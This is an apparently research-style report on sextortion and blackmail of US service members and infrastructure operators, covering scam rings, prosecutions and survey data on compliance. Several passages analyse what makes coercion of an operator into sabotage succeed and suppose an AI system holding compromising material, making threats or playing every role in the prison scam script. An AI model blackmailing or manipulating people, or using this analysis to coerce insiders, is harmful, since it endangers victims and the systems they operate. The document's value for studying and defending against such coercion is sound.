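# Sextortion and Blackmail of Military and Critical-Infrastructure Personnel

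## What are sextortion, blackmail and kompromat?

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat to reveal damaging information. Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images, messages or allegations, real or fabricated. Kompromat is the Russian word for compromising material collected to discredit or control someone. Criminals mostly use such material to get money. Intelligence services have used it to get secrets, and either could try to use it to force someone to commit sabotage.

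A blackmailer might want much more than money from people in sensitive jobs, such as service members, officials and operators. Operators are people whose jobs give them hands-on control of a weapon, a plant, a network or another critical system. A coerced insider is someone who misuses legitimate access because of a threat.

### What the words cover

Researchers broadly agree on what sextortion is. Ray and Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, reviewed 24 empirical studies and found the same three components throughout: a threat, intimate images that the offender threatens to share, and a demand. Twenty-two of the studies confined the term to images, while two also counted things like evidence that the victim had visited pornographic sites. The wider meaning suits military cases better, because some people who blackmail troops threaten an accusation rather than a picture. (The word has another use,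 for officials and bosses who demand sex in return for a permit or a job. That is a different problem, and Ray and Henry left those studies out.)

Sextortion relies on the threat to release intimate images, and often the images are never released. In *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data*, a study of 111 American court cases, Wang and Pei (2026) use this to distinguish sextortion from other abuse of intimate images, because the offender's aim is continuing control or gain rather than exposure. Still, offenders carried out the threat in about half of the incidents in one survey of 18-to-25-year-olds that Ray and Henry summarise, and in 40 percent of those in an interview study. Many offenders in that literature are current or former partners, who may want revenge more than money, so the figures may not apply to strangers who run sextortion as a business.

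Unlike sextortion and blackmail, kompromat refers to the material rather than the demand. The term comes from the jargon of Stalin's secret police. Alena Ledeneva, a scholar of Russian informal politics, defined it in a 2007 article for Montrose Associates as compromising material used as potential blackmail. The blackmail is only potential because a service may record a visitor with no specific plan and keep the file for years, or publish it without making a demand. In 1999 Russian television showed a man resembling the country's prosecutor general, Yury Skuratov, in bed with two women. Skuratov had begun investigating corruption around President Yeltsin, and he later lost his post. Whoever released the tape wanted him gone, and it is much easier to remove someone with compromising material than to make them obey. A common way to produce such material is the honey trap, a staged sexual or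 romantic encounter meant to recruit or compromise someone.

Legal theorists draw the lines differently. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, starts from the principle that a threat is normally as permissible as the act threatened. Threatening not to sell is bargaining because a seller may refuse to sell, while threatening to break a debtor's legs is extortion because the violence is forbidden. Blackmail is the puzzling exception. An acquaintance may tell a wife that her husband is unfaithful, but may not ask the husband for $10,000 to keep quiet. By this test, much sextortion is extortion rather than blackmail, since publishing someone's intimate images without consent is a crime in many places. "Blackmail" here covers both, because the distinction hardly affects whether the pressure works.

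Statutes are narrower than ordinary speech. The federal offence, in the U.S. Code's *Blackmail* section (2017), covers only a threat to inform on someone for breaking federal law, and only a demand for money or another valuable thing. The maximum sentence is a year. Military law has a broader offence: under the U.S. Code's *Art. 127. Extortion*, the threat may aim at "anything of value or any acquittance, advantage, or immunity." A demand to leave a door unlocked fits that wording more comfortably. But the article binds only people who are themselves subject to military law, so it reaches a sergeant who blackmails a private and not a scammer overseas. (Other criminal laws fill some of these gaps.)

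### Bribery, deception and violence

A bribe makes compliance more attractive, and someone who turns it down is usually no worse off than before, whereas blackmail threatens harm to a person who refuses. After complying, a bribed insider has some reason to want the arrangement to continue, while a blackmailed one wants it to end.

Blackmail differs from deception because the victim knows that the demand is illegitimate and has to decide what to do about it. People who are deceived don't know what they are really doing, or whom they are doing it for. For example, an engineer who follows forged instructions from head office thinks they are genuine, and so is not giving in to a threat.

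Threats of violence are more like blackmail, because the target knows what is happening and is afraid. But a violent person can inflict the harm directly, while a blackmailer has to work through other people, such as a spouse who leaves or a commander who opens an inquiry. The target can therefore tell those people first, an option that someone facing a beating doesn't have. Confessing may do the target great harm, but it leaves the blackmailer with much less leverage.

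In practice, these methods overlap. Sextortion often begins with deception through a fake profile. East German intelligence sent men to court lonely secretaries in West German offices. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, distinguish these "Romeo" operations from coercive honey traps because the women often spied out of real affection. The same love affair could lead someone to spy out of affection or, if anyone made a threat, under coercion.

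### The parts of a blackmail attempt

Until recently, a sextortionist had to get an intimate picture from the victim, usually by trading pictures online. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on how generative AI affects police investigations, describes how current tools make this unnecessary by fabricating an explicit picture from an ordinary social media photograph. A blameless private life therefore protects people less than it did. A fake may frighten them less, though, since someone with nothing to confess can more easily take it to a supervisor.

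Blackmail material gives leverage only if the target fears someone seeing it. Nolo's *Blackmail*, a short legal definition, lists the usual audiences: the public, family, a spouse and associates. For someone in uniform, the employer belongs near the top of the list. *Sextortion*, a Military Times article by Meghann Myers from about 2016, describes a junior sailor who told his supervisor that a woman online was threatening to send out a video of him. The supervisor sensibly asked whether she had the names of anyone he knew. A blackmailer can also change the audience. In one variant that Myers describes, a man phones the target and claims to be the father of the girl in the pictures, who he says is underage. This shifts the target's fear from his friends to the police.

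The blackmailer then demands money, information, or a physical or technical act. Money is by far the simplest demand. The target needs no special access, the payment can go unnoticed at work, and the blackmailer knows at once whether it has arrived. Information is harder because a blackmailer without other sources may not be able to tell whether a document is genuine, outdated or doctored. An act, such as disabling an alarm or changing a setting in a control system, is harder still. The target has to be on shift, have the right access, and carry out the steps correctly in front of colleagues. The act may also endanger people the target knows.

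A deadline leaves the target little time to think or talk to anyone. Deadlines matter more when the blackmailer wants sabotage, which may be useful only on a particular night, than when he wants money, which is still useful if it arrives late. Blackmailers who want money can easily time their demands to military paydays. An official at the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), which investigates crimes in the Navy and Marine Corps, told Myers that the scammers know troops get paid on the first and the fifteenth.

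Finally, the blackmailer needs a way to check that the target complied. This is trivial for a bank transfer but may be very hard for an act inside a secure building, where an operator who says "I did it, but the backup kicked in" may be lying or telling the truth. The target has a similar problem. Berman points out that a blackmail proposal combines a threat to speak with an offer to stay silent, and the target can't verify the offer because nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. The target has reason to doubt it. In an analysis of a Reddit forum for sextortion victims, which Ray and Henry cite, the offender demanded more in 93 percent of the cases where the victim paid. The true rate may be lower, because people who post on such a forum are probably the ones for whom paying didn't work.

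### What the target can do, and what counts as success

A person who receives such a threat can pay the money or do whatever else is demanded. They can stall by pleading, haggling or asking for time. They can refuse, which often means blocking the account and waiting. They can self-report, which means telling their employer, command or security office about the threat or the conduct behind it. Some harm themselves. NCIS told Myers that at least four people in the United Kingdom had killed themselves after sextortion, including a 17-year-old boy.

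A victim may respond in more than one of these ways, and the order matters. Someone may pay twice, stall, and then report, which looks like success to the blackmailer at first. Wang and Pei describe adult victims' responses as running from panic and compliance to blocking and reporting. Panic isn't a decision, and a panicking person may do any of the others badly.

Whether blackmail "works" depends on what the blackmailer wants. A scammer who sends a thousand messages and gets forty payments has done well, even if most of the other targets went to the police. Someone who wants a particular operator to do a particular thing needs reliable action, which means that the operator does what was demanded correctly, on time and without disclosing it, and does it again if told to. A target who transfers $200 and then confesses to the chaplain has not met that standard, and neither has one who turns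 a valve the wrong way because his hands are shaking.

A blackmailer gets reliable action from a threatened operator only if all four conditions are met, so the plan is less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the operator has an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, given that he has met the ones before it. The blackmailer then gets reliable action about 41 percent of the time. Real chances could be higher or lower, and a single act of sabotage needs no repetition.

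### What service members and operators stand to lose

Service members whose pictures are leaked face humiliation and perhaps a broken marriage, as civilians do, but the military can also punish them. American military law covers some private conduct that a civilian boss could do little about, including extramarital sex in certain circumstances, and the consequences range from a reprimand to loss of rank, court-martial and discharge. Plant operators are not subject to military law, but a utility can withdraw their access to the site, which may end a career in a specialised trade.

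Investigators give similar reasons why blackmailers target service members. The Defense Department's *These Social Media Scams Affect the Military* says they are often young men away from home with an online presence, have a steady income, have careers that demand a higher standard of conduct, and hold clearances and know things that might interest an adversary. A page from Shaw Air Force Base, drawing on an Air Force investigators' pamphlet, adds their knowledge of tactics and training. The Army News Service's *Investigators urge vigilance as 'sextortion' scam continues to target Soldiers* also cites clearances and conduct rules.

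These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and some of the reasons are better supported than others. Young men are also the usual victims of financial sextortion among civilians. Ray and Henry note that most of those who report it to Australia's online safety regulator are men between 18 and 24. Steady pay and fear for one's career plausibly make troops more profitable targets. The point about secrets is more speculative. The scammers in Myers's article asked for money, and officials told her they feared a foreign government might use the same trick for something else. An NCIS spokesman did say that a man who believes he has received child pornography is "willing to do anything," but the rest of his sentence was about paying, and nobody had tested whether "anything" would include sabotage.

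### Clearances, reliability programs and the two-person rule

Employers in this world have expected blackmail for a long time, and three of their precautions come up repeatedly.

A security clearance is permission to handle classified information. Before granting one, the American government looks into a person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and conduct, partly to find anything that would expose them to pressure. It keeps reviewing them afterwards and can suspend or withdraw the clearance, which often means losing the job that depends on it. A blackmailer can do neither, and the sailor in Myers's article advised others that a scammer's threat to revoke a clearance is likely empty.

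A personnel reliability program continuously screens people who work with nuclear weapons or comparably dangerous systems. It goes further than a clearance because it assesses whether someone is fit to do the work today. Supervisors and medical staff watch for drinking, debt, distress and erratic behaviour, and members have to report their own problems. A commander who has doubts about someone can take them off the work without waiting for proof of wrongdoing.

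The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present, or to agree, before a critical act, as with missile launch crews. Each should know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A coerced insider working under the rule has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and a blackmailer who compromises both people runs the risk that either might confess. However, the rule covers only certain acts. One person with the right password may still be able to do plenty of damage, such as by copying a file or changing a network setting.

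Charney, a psychiatrist who has interviewed convicted spies, and his co-author Irvin call coercion the least reliable way to recruit a spy, because a coerced person cooperates only as far as necessary and tries to escape as soon as possible. They also concede that the standard list of motives for spying (money, ideology, coercion and ego) rests on conventional wisdom rather than scientific research. Their view is therefore only a reasonable starting point for judging how reliably a threat of exposure makes military and critical-infrastructure personnel comply.

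Most of the evidence concerns human blackmailers, but the definitions and the standard of reliable action would also apply if an AI system held the material and made the threat. The system would still need material, an audience the operator fears and some way to check the result. It might be better or worse than a person at getting each of these, and the operator might react to it differently.

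## How did sextortion rings target US service members?

Most of the public record on sextortion of American troops concerns two criminal businesses. One worked from offices in the Philippines, and Navy investigators became aware of it in 2012. The other was a ring of South Carolina prisoners who used smuggled smartphones from about 2015. The two appear to have been unconnected, and they frightened people in different ways.

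### The Philippine offices

NCIS learned of the Philippine scam partly from Facebook. According to Myers, the company's Singapore office told NCIS that sailors and Marines had reported many Philippine-based accounts as likely scams. The accounts used women's names and pictures. Some of the early ones used photographs of real female Marines because, an NCIS intelligence specialist explained, a Marine is more likely to accept a friend request from another Marine.

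The scammers also exploited service members' online friendships. The U.S. Navy's *NCIS Warns Sailors following Spike in 'Sextortion' Cases* (2016), which concerns the submarine base at New London, describes sailors who accepted a stranger's friend request because she was already friends with their classmates from submarine school or boot camp. The scammer had sent requests to everyone in the group, and each acceptance made her look more real to the next person. The fake profiles often had few posts and little personal detail.

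The conversation soon turned sexual and moved to a video call, often on Skype. The scammer played a pornographic recording of a woman, encouraged the man to join in, and recorded him. (The person who contacted the sailor in Myers's article said she couldn't talk because her microphone was broken.) The scammer then threatened to send the video to the man's family and friends. The scam could take a few minutes or a couple of weeks.

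An NCIS agent at New London said that blackmailers usually demanded $500 to $1,500 by wire transfer and that most of the money went to the Philippines. The sailor's blackmailer asked for only $150. Experts told Myers that a low first demand was common, which makes sense because a small payment shows who is worth pressing for more. A U.S. Army pamphlet mentions service members who paid more than $11,000.

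Perpetrators targeted at least 160 service members between August 2012 and May 2016, according to the Navy's article. NCIS had confirmed more than 50 incidents, with combined losses of more than $45,000. Later in 2016, NCIS told Myers it had received about 300 reports in four years, including 60 in 2014 and more than 120 in 2016. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI) had received about 70 since 2012. Army investigators cited only "a handful," but the Army is the largest service, so the low count probably reflects its record-keeping more than soldiers' caution.

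These counts include sextortion from anywhere, so the Philippine share is unknown. The OSI spokeswoman named Ivory Coast as another particular concern, and some of the scammers were American. An NCIS division chief thought incidents were increasing, but she said part of the rise in the counts came from the agency's efforts to get people to report.

American troops were among the targets of an international sextortion scam run over video calls. In two days of raids in 2014, which INTERPOL (2014) helped to coordinate, Philippine police arrested 58 people, and investigators identified between 190 and 195 people working for the groups behind the scam. The agents worked in call-centre-style offices. Their employers trained them and rewarded those who hit their financial targets with cash, holidays or mobile phones. Demands ranged from $500 to $15,000, and the victims lived in Britain, Singapore,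 Hong Kong, Indonesia and the United States, among other places.

A police official told The Philippine Star, in *58 arrested global sextortion network* (2014), that an agent earned 22,000 to 90,000 pesos (roughly $500 to $2,000 at the time) for each "successful" attempt. Victims typically paid about that much, so the official may have been describing the ransom rather than the agent's cut. The police had found the offices by tracing internet addresses and records from local money-transfer shops, according to *Remittances, IP addresses led to arrest of 58 'sextortionists' in PH* (2014).

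The raid that American officials describe most concretely took place in 2016. The NCIS specialist told Myers that Philippine police had arrested "an office of 50" that had a payroll and paid bonuses to its most successful swindlers. The raids that the press covered that year were smaller. *PH: Police arrest 27 sextortionists* (Dissent, 2016), a DataBreaches.net post, relayed a report that police had arrested 27 people in a March raid on an online marketing firm in Cabanatuan City. *28 nabbed for 'sextortion'* (2016) reported 28 arrests in Olongapo City in June. The specialist may have been combining these two raids, which total 55 arrests, or she may have meant one that got less attention. The trade continued, and in February 2017 police arrested another 30 people at a supposed web-marketing business, as IBTimes UK reported in *30 arrested as 'cybersex den' disguised as call centre is busted*.

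None of this had led to convictions on behalf of American troops by late 2016, when NCIS told Myers that it had been unable to prosecute a single perpetrator. The Philippine authorities required victims to file complaints in person, and a sailor who had just paid several hundred dollars to keep a video private had little reason to fly there and describe it to the police.

### The girlfriend, the father and the policeman

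The South Carolina prisoners did not need video for their scheme. *5 Inmates Among 15 Defendants Indicted for Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina, described it in November 2018, when prosecutors charged five prisoners and ten people who had collected money for them. Army Times added details from a warrant, and together the two accounts describe a scheme with three parts.

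A prisoner joined a dating website posing as a woman of 18 or 19 and looked for young men in the military. After they matched, he moved the conversation to text messages, which continued for several hours to several days. He then sent nude pictures of a young woman that he had found on the internet and asked for nude pictures and personal information in return.

Soon after the exchange, someone claiming to be the woman's father contacted the service member from a different number. This was often a different prisoner. He said she was under 18, despite the age on her profile, and threatened to go to the police or the military authorities unless the service member paid. He usually said the money was for his daughter's counselling or hospital treatment after the trauma of the messages, or sometimes just for a new phone.

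In some cases another prisoner then called, pretending to be a police officer, and threatened to arrest the man unless he paid more. Myers reports that one impostor posed as an NCIS agent.

The service member sent the money through Western Union, MoneyGram, PayPal or Walmart to a money mule (someone who collects criminal proceeds and passes them on) in North or South Carolina. The mule put the money on a prepaid debit card and gave the prisoner the number, or paid it into his prison account through JPay, a payment company that serves inmates. JPay also handled payments for the prison's tablet computers, so the prisoners could use the proceeds to keep the scheme going, as Army Times points out.

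This script was probably more frightening than the Philippine one, because a man who believes he has exchanged sexual pictures with a child expects prison rather than embarrassment. The prisoners also threatened him with a dishonourable discharge. The father's story about medical bills made payment look more like compensation than giving in to a threat. The false policeman kept the victim from going to the police for help, because the victim thought they had already contacted him and wanted him to pay.

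The scheme relied on deception as much as on blackmail. The men were wrong about who was threatening them and about what they themselves had done. Without the lie about the woman's age, the material was hardly compromising. Reporting the threat would often have exposed that lie. When a sailor or Marine reports such a case, NCIS checks the pictures against a database of known exploited children. According to the Navy's article, real investigators also give notice of a criminal inquiry in person rather than by text or phone.

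The prisoners who made the calls needed little beyond the ability to text convincingly and put on a voice. An AI system that can do both could follow the same script and play all three parts. But the prisoners also depended on people outside to pick up cash from shops, and those people left names on the receipts.

### The prosecutions

NCIS opened its investigation, Operation Surprise Party, in January 2017. The November 2018 charges were its first phase, and Stars and Stripes reported that more than 250 other people were under investigation. The prisoners came from several South Carolina prisons, which NCIS declined to name. Time reported that some were serving sentences for armed robbery, kidnapping or murder.

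Three of the resulting cases include enough detail to compare. *SCDC Prisoner Sentenced to Consecutive Federal Prison Term* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2019) describes Jimmy Dunbar, who was already serving 30 years for crimes including murder and kidnapping. *South Carolina Inmate Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2021), from the same office, covers Wendell Wilkins, who was serving 12 years for attempted armed robbery. A 2023 release with the same main title covers Dexter Lawrence, who was serving 22 years for armed robbery and carjacking. The averages below are the money divided by the number of victims.

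| Prisoner | Period | Money received | Known victims | Average per victim | Federal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar | September 2016 to January 2017 | about $29,598 | at least 17 | about $1,740 | 46 months |
| Wilkins | February 2016 to January 2018 | at least $74,000 | at least 25 | about $2,960 | 66 months |
| Lawrence | March 2016 to May 2017 | $60,004 | at least 25 | about $2,400 | 70 months |

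Each man must finish his state sentence before the federal one begins. Another 46 months may not do much to deter someone with 30 years to serve.

Army investigators built a separate case after a service member killed himself in December 2017 rather than pay. *SCDC Inmate Sentenced To Federal Prison for Laundering Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2024) names Javarius Teague as the prisoner who led the conspiracy to hide where the money came from. The judge sentenced him to 33 months and ordered him to pay $2,210 in restitution. *Prisoner sentenced for sextortion scheme targeting troops* (South, 2024) reports that four women and men who pleaded guilty to money laundering received four to fourteen months each. It also dates the scheme from at least 2016 to 2022. If that is right, the scheme continued for more than four years after the death that exposed it and more than three after the arrests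 in Operation Surprise Party.

Sharman's *Fifth South Carolina Prisoner Sentenced in "Sextortion" Scams Targeting Military Members* mentions two more state prisoners sentenced for blackmail in a similar scheme that led a young soldier to kill himself.

### How many victims, and how much money?

Official totals for the prison scheme differ. When NCIS announced the arrests in 2018, it said the ring had taken more than $560,000 from 442 service members in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. In the Wilkins release of 2021, the U.S. Attorney's Office put the total at more than 300 military victims and more than $350,000, and said several of those victims had died by suicide.

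Differences in how agencies count can't fully explain the gap, because the U.S. Attorney at the time used the higher figures in 2018, when WSOC-TV reported her saying that inmates had extorted more than $560,000 from more than 400 people. Her office published the lower figures less than three years later without explaining the change. "More than 300" is technically consistent with 442, but an office that still stood by 442 would probably have given that number.

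The most likely reason, though this is a guess, is that the later count was narrower. In 2018 investigators were describing everything they had found, and most of the suspects had not yet been charged. By 2021 prosecutors may have counted only the victims they could connect to defendants they had taken to court. The average loss per victim fits this explanation, because it fell only slightly, from about $1,270 in 2018 to about $1,170 in 2021, which is roughly what one would expect if the cases left out were typical.

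Dunbar, Wilkins and Lawrence made much more than these averages. Together they received about $163,600 from at least 67 victims, or around $2,440 per victim. If those victims are all included in the 2021 total and none is counted twice, the three men took nearly half the money from less than a quarter of the victims, and the other victims lost about $800 on average. Prosecutors presumably pursued the prisoners who had made the most.

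For comparison, the Navy's early figures average roughly $900 per confirmed incident, which is within the usual range of a single demand. The threat of a child-pornography charge may have extracted more money than the threat of an embarrassing video, but the comparison is weak because the Navy's incidents and the prosecutors' victims were identified in different ways. All these averages also overstate what a typical victim lost, because a few people paid $10,000 or more.

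### Why the counts give no compliance rate

The compliance rate, or the share of threatened people who gave in, is hard to estimate because investigators have only a rough idea of how many people gave in and hardly any idea of how many the rings threatened.

The official counts cover only people who reported the scam and people whose payments investigators traced. They miss anyone who blocked the account and told no one, and they include someone who paid once and kept quiet only if an investigator traced the payment. The counts from the prison cases are the most skewed. Prosecutors identified Wilkins's 25 victims by tracing the money he received, so all 25 were people who had paid.

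The Navy's early figures look more promising, because they seem to give both a total and a subset. Dividing 50 confirmed incidents by 160 targets gives 31 percent. But the Navy's article does not say that everyone in a confirmed incident paid, or that everyone it counted as a target ever received a demand. (When a local paper reported the same figures, in The Day's *Navy sees increase in 'sextortion' cases; NCIS warns sailors about online behavior*, it left no distinction between the two groups and attributed the whole loss to the 160.)

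Even with a reliable figure for the people who came forward, we would know little about the rest. Suppose that 50 of the 160 paid, and that the scammers threatened another 340 service members whom NCIS never heard about. The 340 is an invented number, but it is plausible for a crime that victims are often too embarrassed to report. The compliance rate across all 500 would be 10 percent if none of the 340 paid and 78 percent if all of them did.

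The pace of the prison scheme offers a slight hint of how people respond to a threat. Wilkins had 25 known victims over two years, or about one a month, and a prisoner with a smartphone has time to approach far more people than that. So most of the people he contacted probably never paid him. But they include men who never answered the first message or wouldn't send a picture, which doesn't show how they would have responded to a threat. Nobody has counted the men who sent a picture, heard from the "father" and still refused to pay.

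### Sextortion of troops since 2019

In March 2019, after the 2018 arrests, the Army's criminal investigators were still warning about "ongoing" scams (Army CID, 2019). The most detailed yearly figures after that come from Sputnik International's *US Army Sees Near Threefold Uptick in Sextortion Cases* (2022), which relays numbers that Army investigators gave the news site Military.com: 56 reports in 2019, 147 in 2020 and 132 in 2021. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in embarrassing the American military, so the figures deserve some caution, although they are plausible compared with the older Navy figures. They also include reports from soldiers' families and cover "revenge porn" as well as sextortion. Reports rose sharply in 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home and online.

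*Sextortion targeting DAF's youngest members, AFOSI warns* (Brading, 2025) quotes an Air Force Office of Special Investigations agent who sees many cases among 18- and 19-year-olds at technical schools, which new airmen attend after basic training. Some scammers now use doctored photographs and AI-generated fakes, and they may ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency. The agent had seen airmen send thousands of dollars, often money they didn't have, and then be told that it wasn't enough or was too late.

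Brading gives no number of Air Force cases, but he cites national figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose reports of financial sextortion rose from 10,731 in 2022 to 26,718 in 2023. Those reports mainly concern children and teenagers. The latest warning from the Navy's investigators, NCIS's *Online RMVE networks target, exploit most vulnerable* (2025), also concerns young people, the children of Navy and Marine Corps families. The offenders it describes include extremist networks as well as people after money.

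Federal prosecutors have had more success abroad than NCIS had in 2016, though the victims in these cases were civilians. In January 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of South Carolina announced charges over the death of a 17-year-old from Rock Hill (*Nigerian Man Extradited to the U.S. After Being Indicted for Sextortion Scheme*). A year later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reported another extradition over a young man's death (*Third Nigerian Extradited to U.S. in Connection With the Sextortion*, 2026). Two more suspects arrived from Nigeria in August 2026 (Arise News, *US Extradites Two Nigerians Over Sextortion Cases Linked To Teen Deaths*). Nigerian police had arrested both three years earlier, so even a successful case moves slowly. A scammer in Lagos now has more reason to fear prosecution than one in Manila did a decade ago, but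 an airman being blackmailed can't count on an arrest before the scammer's deadline.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Removal may come too late if the blackmailer has already sent the picture to a commander, but it limits how far the picture can spread.

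### Did any ring ask for secrets or access?

Military investigators have warned for years that sextortionists might demand something other than money. Daniel Andrews, who directed the Army's computer crime unit, said that a victim who gives in could face demands for more payments, more sexual images, "sensitive military information, or access to Army systems and facilities" (Army CID, 2017).

He was describing what might happen. According to the same notice, soldiers had actually reported scammers coming back for a second or third payment. The officials who told Myers they feared foreign governments' involvement gave no example either. In the South Carolina cases, the prisoners wanted money. They also asked for nude pictures and "other personal information", which could mean almost anything, but the charges were for fraud, extortion and money laundering, and none alleged that anyone had sought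 military secrets.

This isn't surprising, since a blackmailer in a South Carolina prison has no obvious buyer for a submarine's maintenance schedule but can use $1,000 on a debit card immediately.

However, the public record would probably miss some cases in which a ring demanded secrets instead of money. A service member who has handed over classified information has committed a serious crime, and so has far more reason to keep quiet than one who has lost a month's pay. Counterintelligence officers who found such a case might well keep it secret. Criminal sextortion of American troops has been common since 2012, but no publicly documented ring has used it to demand secrets, access or sabotage, so there is no way to tell from these cases whether service members would have complied.

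Some blackmailers want things other than money. The OSI agent in Brading's article described current and former partners who threaten to post intimate pictures unless the victim stays in the relationship or gives up certain friends. The victim can be made to keep complying for months. But these demands concern the victim's private life, and a partner who sees the victim every day can easily check whether he or she has obeyed.

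Foreign intelligence services approach American soldiers online, often by offering them something. In Army Times' *Soldiers being contacted by adversaries on LinkedIn, Reddit, Army says* (2025), an Army counterintelligence agent says that adversaries target soldiers every day on LinkedIn, Reddit and the job site Indeed, and that many soldiers rely on a second job. *'Are you a spy?' Army warns against falling for a honeypot* (Slayton, 2026) describes the Army's 2026 Valentine's Day warning that soldiers should be suspicious of strangers who flirt with them. An approach like that could end in blackmail, but it need not. A soldier who believes he is writing reports for a consulting firm may keep sending them as long as he is paid, without anyone threatening him.

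## How do people respond to a threat of exposure?

Surveys reach people the military counts miss, including those who blocked the sender and never mentioned it. The respondents are mostly civilians, and the most detailed survey covers teenagers. Their answers still give a rough idea of how many people give in, how many tell someone, and how often blackmailers carry out their threats.

### Paying and meeting other demands

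The fullest recent figures are in Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025). Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. It asked whether, before they turned 18, anyone had threatened to share a sexual image of them to make them do something. The 285 who said yes described what the blackmailer wanted the first time this happened and how they responded.

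Of the 285 people, about 22 percent faced a demand for money and 7 percent paid. If everyone who paid had been asked to, roughly a third of those asked for money paid at least some. The same calculation gives higher compliance rates for most other demands.

| Demand | Victims who faced it | Victims who did it | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose or act a certain way in pictures | 22% | 17% | 77% |
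| Sexual activity online, such as by webcam | 19% | 12% | 63% |
| Send sexual images of someone else | 17% | 10% | 59% |
| Stay in or return to a relationship | 25% | 14% | 56% |
| Send more sexual images of themselves | 39% | 18% | 46% |
| Meet in person | 31% | 14% | 45% |
| Pay money | 22% | 7% | 32% |

Thorn published the two middle columns but not the last one, which isn't a true compliance rate because the figures come from separate questions and some victims did things that no blackmailer had asked for. Four percent, for example, said they had physically hurt someone else, although none reported a demand to do so. Still, the table suggests that teenagers threatened with exposure often give the blackmailer something, and that money isn't the easiest thing to get from them. A 14-year-old may not have $500 but can take a picture in a few seconds. A sergeant with a salary might find it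 much easier to pay.

The row about images of someone else is the most relevant to coerced insiders because that demand involves betraying another person. Of the roughly 48 victims who faced it, about 28 sent pictures of someone else, such as a friend or sibling. Although these victims were children and sending a picture takes no skill, their responses show that people may keep complying even when a demand harms a third party.

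Victims who knew the blackmailer only online were more likely to face a demand for money than those who knew the blackmailer in person (25 percent versus 17 percent), but less likely to pay (6 percent versus 9 percent). Victims who were 16 or 17 at the time, the closest in age to new recruits, also tended to resist: 29 percent faced a demand for money and 4 percent paid. All of these groups are small (in the last, about 26 people faced a demand and 4 paid), so the differences are suggestive at best.

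The FBI keeps the largest set of American records on adults. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, according to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, and CyberScoop cites total extortion losses of $122.5 million and more than 75,000 reports of sextortion. The FBI referred only about 5,700 of the sextortion reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which suggests that most of the rest concerned adults.

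Losses average about $1,370 per extortion complaint, but we can't work out from this how many people paid. If those who paid lost $3,000 on average, then 46 percent of those who complained had paid, but if they lost $10,000 on average, only 14 percent had.

### When the blackmailer has nothing

Some blackmailers are bluffing. In a common kind of spam, the sender claims to have infected the recipient's computer, filmed him watching pornography, and copied his address book. The sender threatens to send the video, which does not exist, to everyone in the address book unless the recipient pays in Bitcoin.

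*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) examined 4,340,736 sextortion emails that a commercial spam filter had caught over about five months. Bitcoin transactions are public, so the researchers could look for payments to the addresses the spammers gave. After removing transfers that didn't look like ransoms, they counted between 2,252 and 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth at least $1.3 million, or a little under $600 each.

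That is about one payment for every 1,900 emails, or 0.05 percent. The filter had stopped every email in the collection, so the money came from people who received other copies, and the figure is not the payment rate for an unsupported bluff. Nobody knows how many copies there were, though an earlier analysis had found a single Bitcoin address in three million messages. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues say their data didn't allow them to work out a conversion rate. The share of all emails sent that led to a payment was probably well below 0.05 percent, while the share among people who opened and read one must have been higher.

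Even so, blackmail emails seem to bring in payments at a higher rate than most spam advertising. In 2008, researchers who infiltrated a spam network counted 28 sales from 350 million emails advertising medicines, or one sale per 12.5 million emails. At that rate, the blackmail spammers would have needed to send almost 29 billion emails to get as many payments as they did.

Many of the emails quoted a password that the recipient had really used. About half of the passwords in a sample the researchers checked appeared in databases that earlier hackers had leaked. A real password makes the rest of the story more believable, though the spammers charged no more when they had one. The threat was empty, and so was the promise to spare anyone who paid, because the spammers reused the same Bitcoin addresses across many emails and usually couldn't tell who had paid.

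A bluff like this makes money only because sending it costs almost nothing, so it is little use against one particular operator. An AI system that merely claimed to hold compromising material would probably meet the same disbelief, however many messages it sent, unless it could include something true and private. (Fabricated images fall somewhere in between, since the target can see that the picture exists.)

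### Telling someone

Some 44 percent of the young people in Thorn's survey blocked the blackmailer's account, the most common response, and 24 percent reported it to the platform. Twenty-three percent told a parent or another trusted relative, 17 percent told friends they knew offline, and 14 percent went to the police. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of those who blocked the blackmailer may have paid first.

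Thorn reports that 16 percent told no one about the threat, but this figure includes only people who took none of the listed actions or just ignored the threat. It excludes, for example, a boy who blocked the account and told no one. Only 47 percent sought help offline, so the share who told no one is between 16 and 53 percent.

Adults are at least as reluctant to speak up. In mid-2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, South Korea and Poland. Henry and Umbach (2024) analyzed the answers and found that 14.5 percent had experienced a threat to spread intimate images of them, and 4.8 percent admitted making such a threat.

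*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) used the same survey to examine what victims did next. It included people whose images someone had secretly taken, stolen, faked or shared, as well as those who had received threats, and asked about each person's most significant experience. About 39 percent had reported it to the police, an online safety agency or a website. Another 14 percent had told someone informally, and 31 percent had told no one. The remaining 16 percent preferred not to say, and many of them had probably told no one either.

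"Reported" is a broad category here because it includes filling in a web form to have a picture removed, which someone can do without telling a spouse or a boss. In earlier surveys that Umbach and colleagues summarise, victims stayed silent more often. In one, 44 percent had told nobody, and in another, 73 percent had turned to no one for help.

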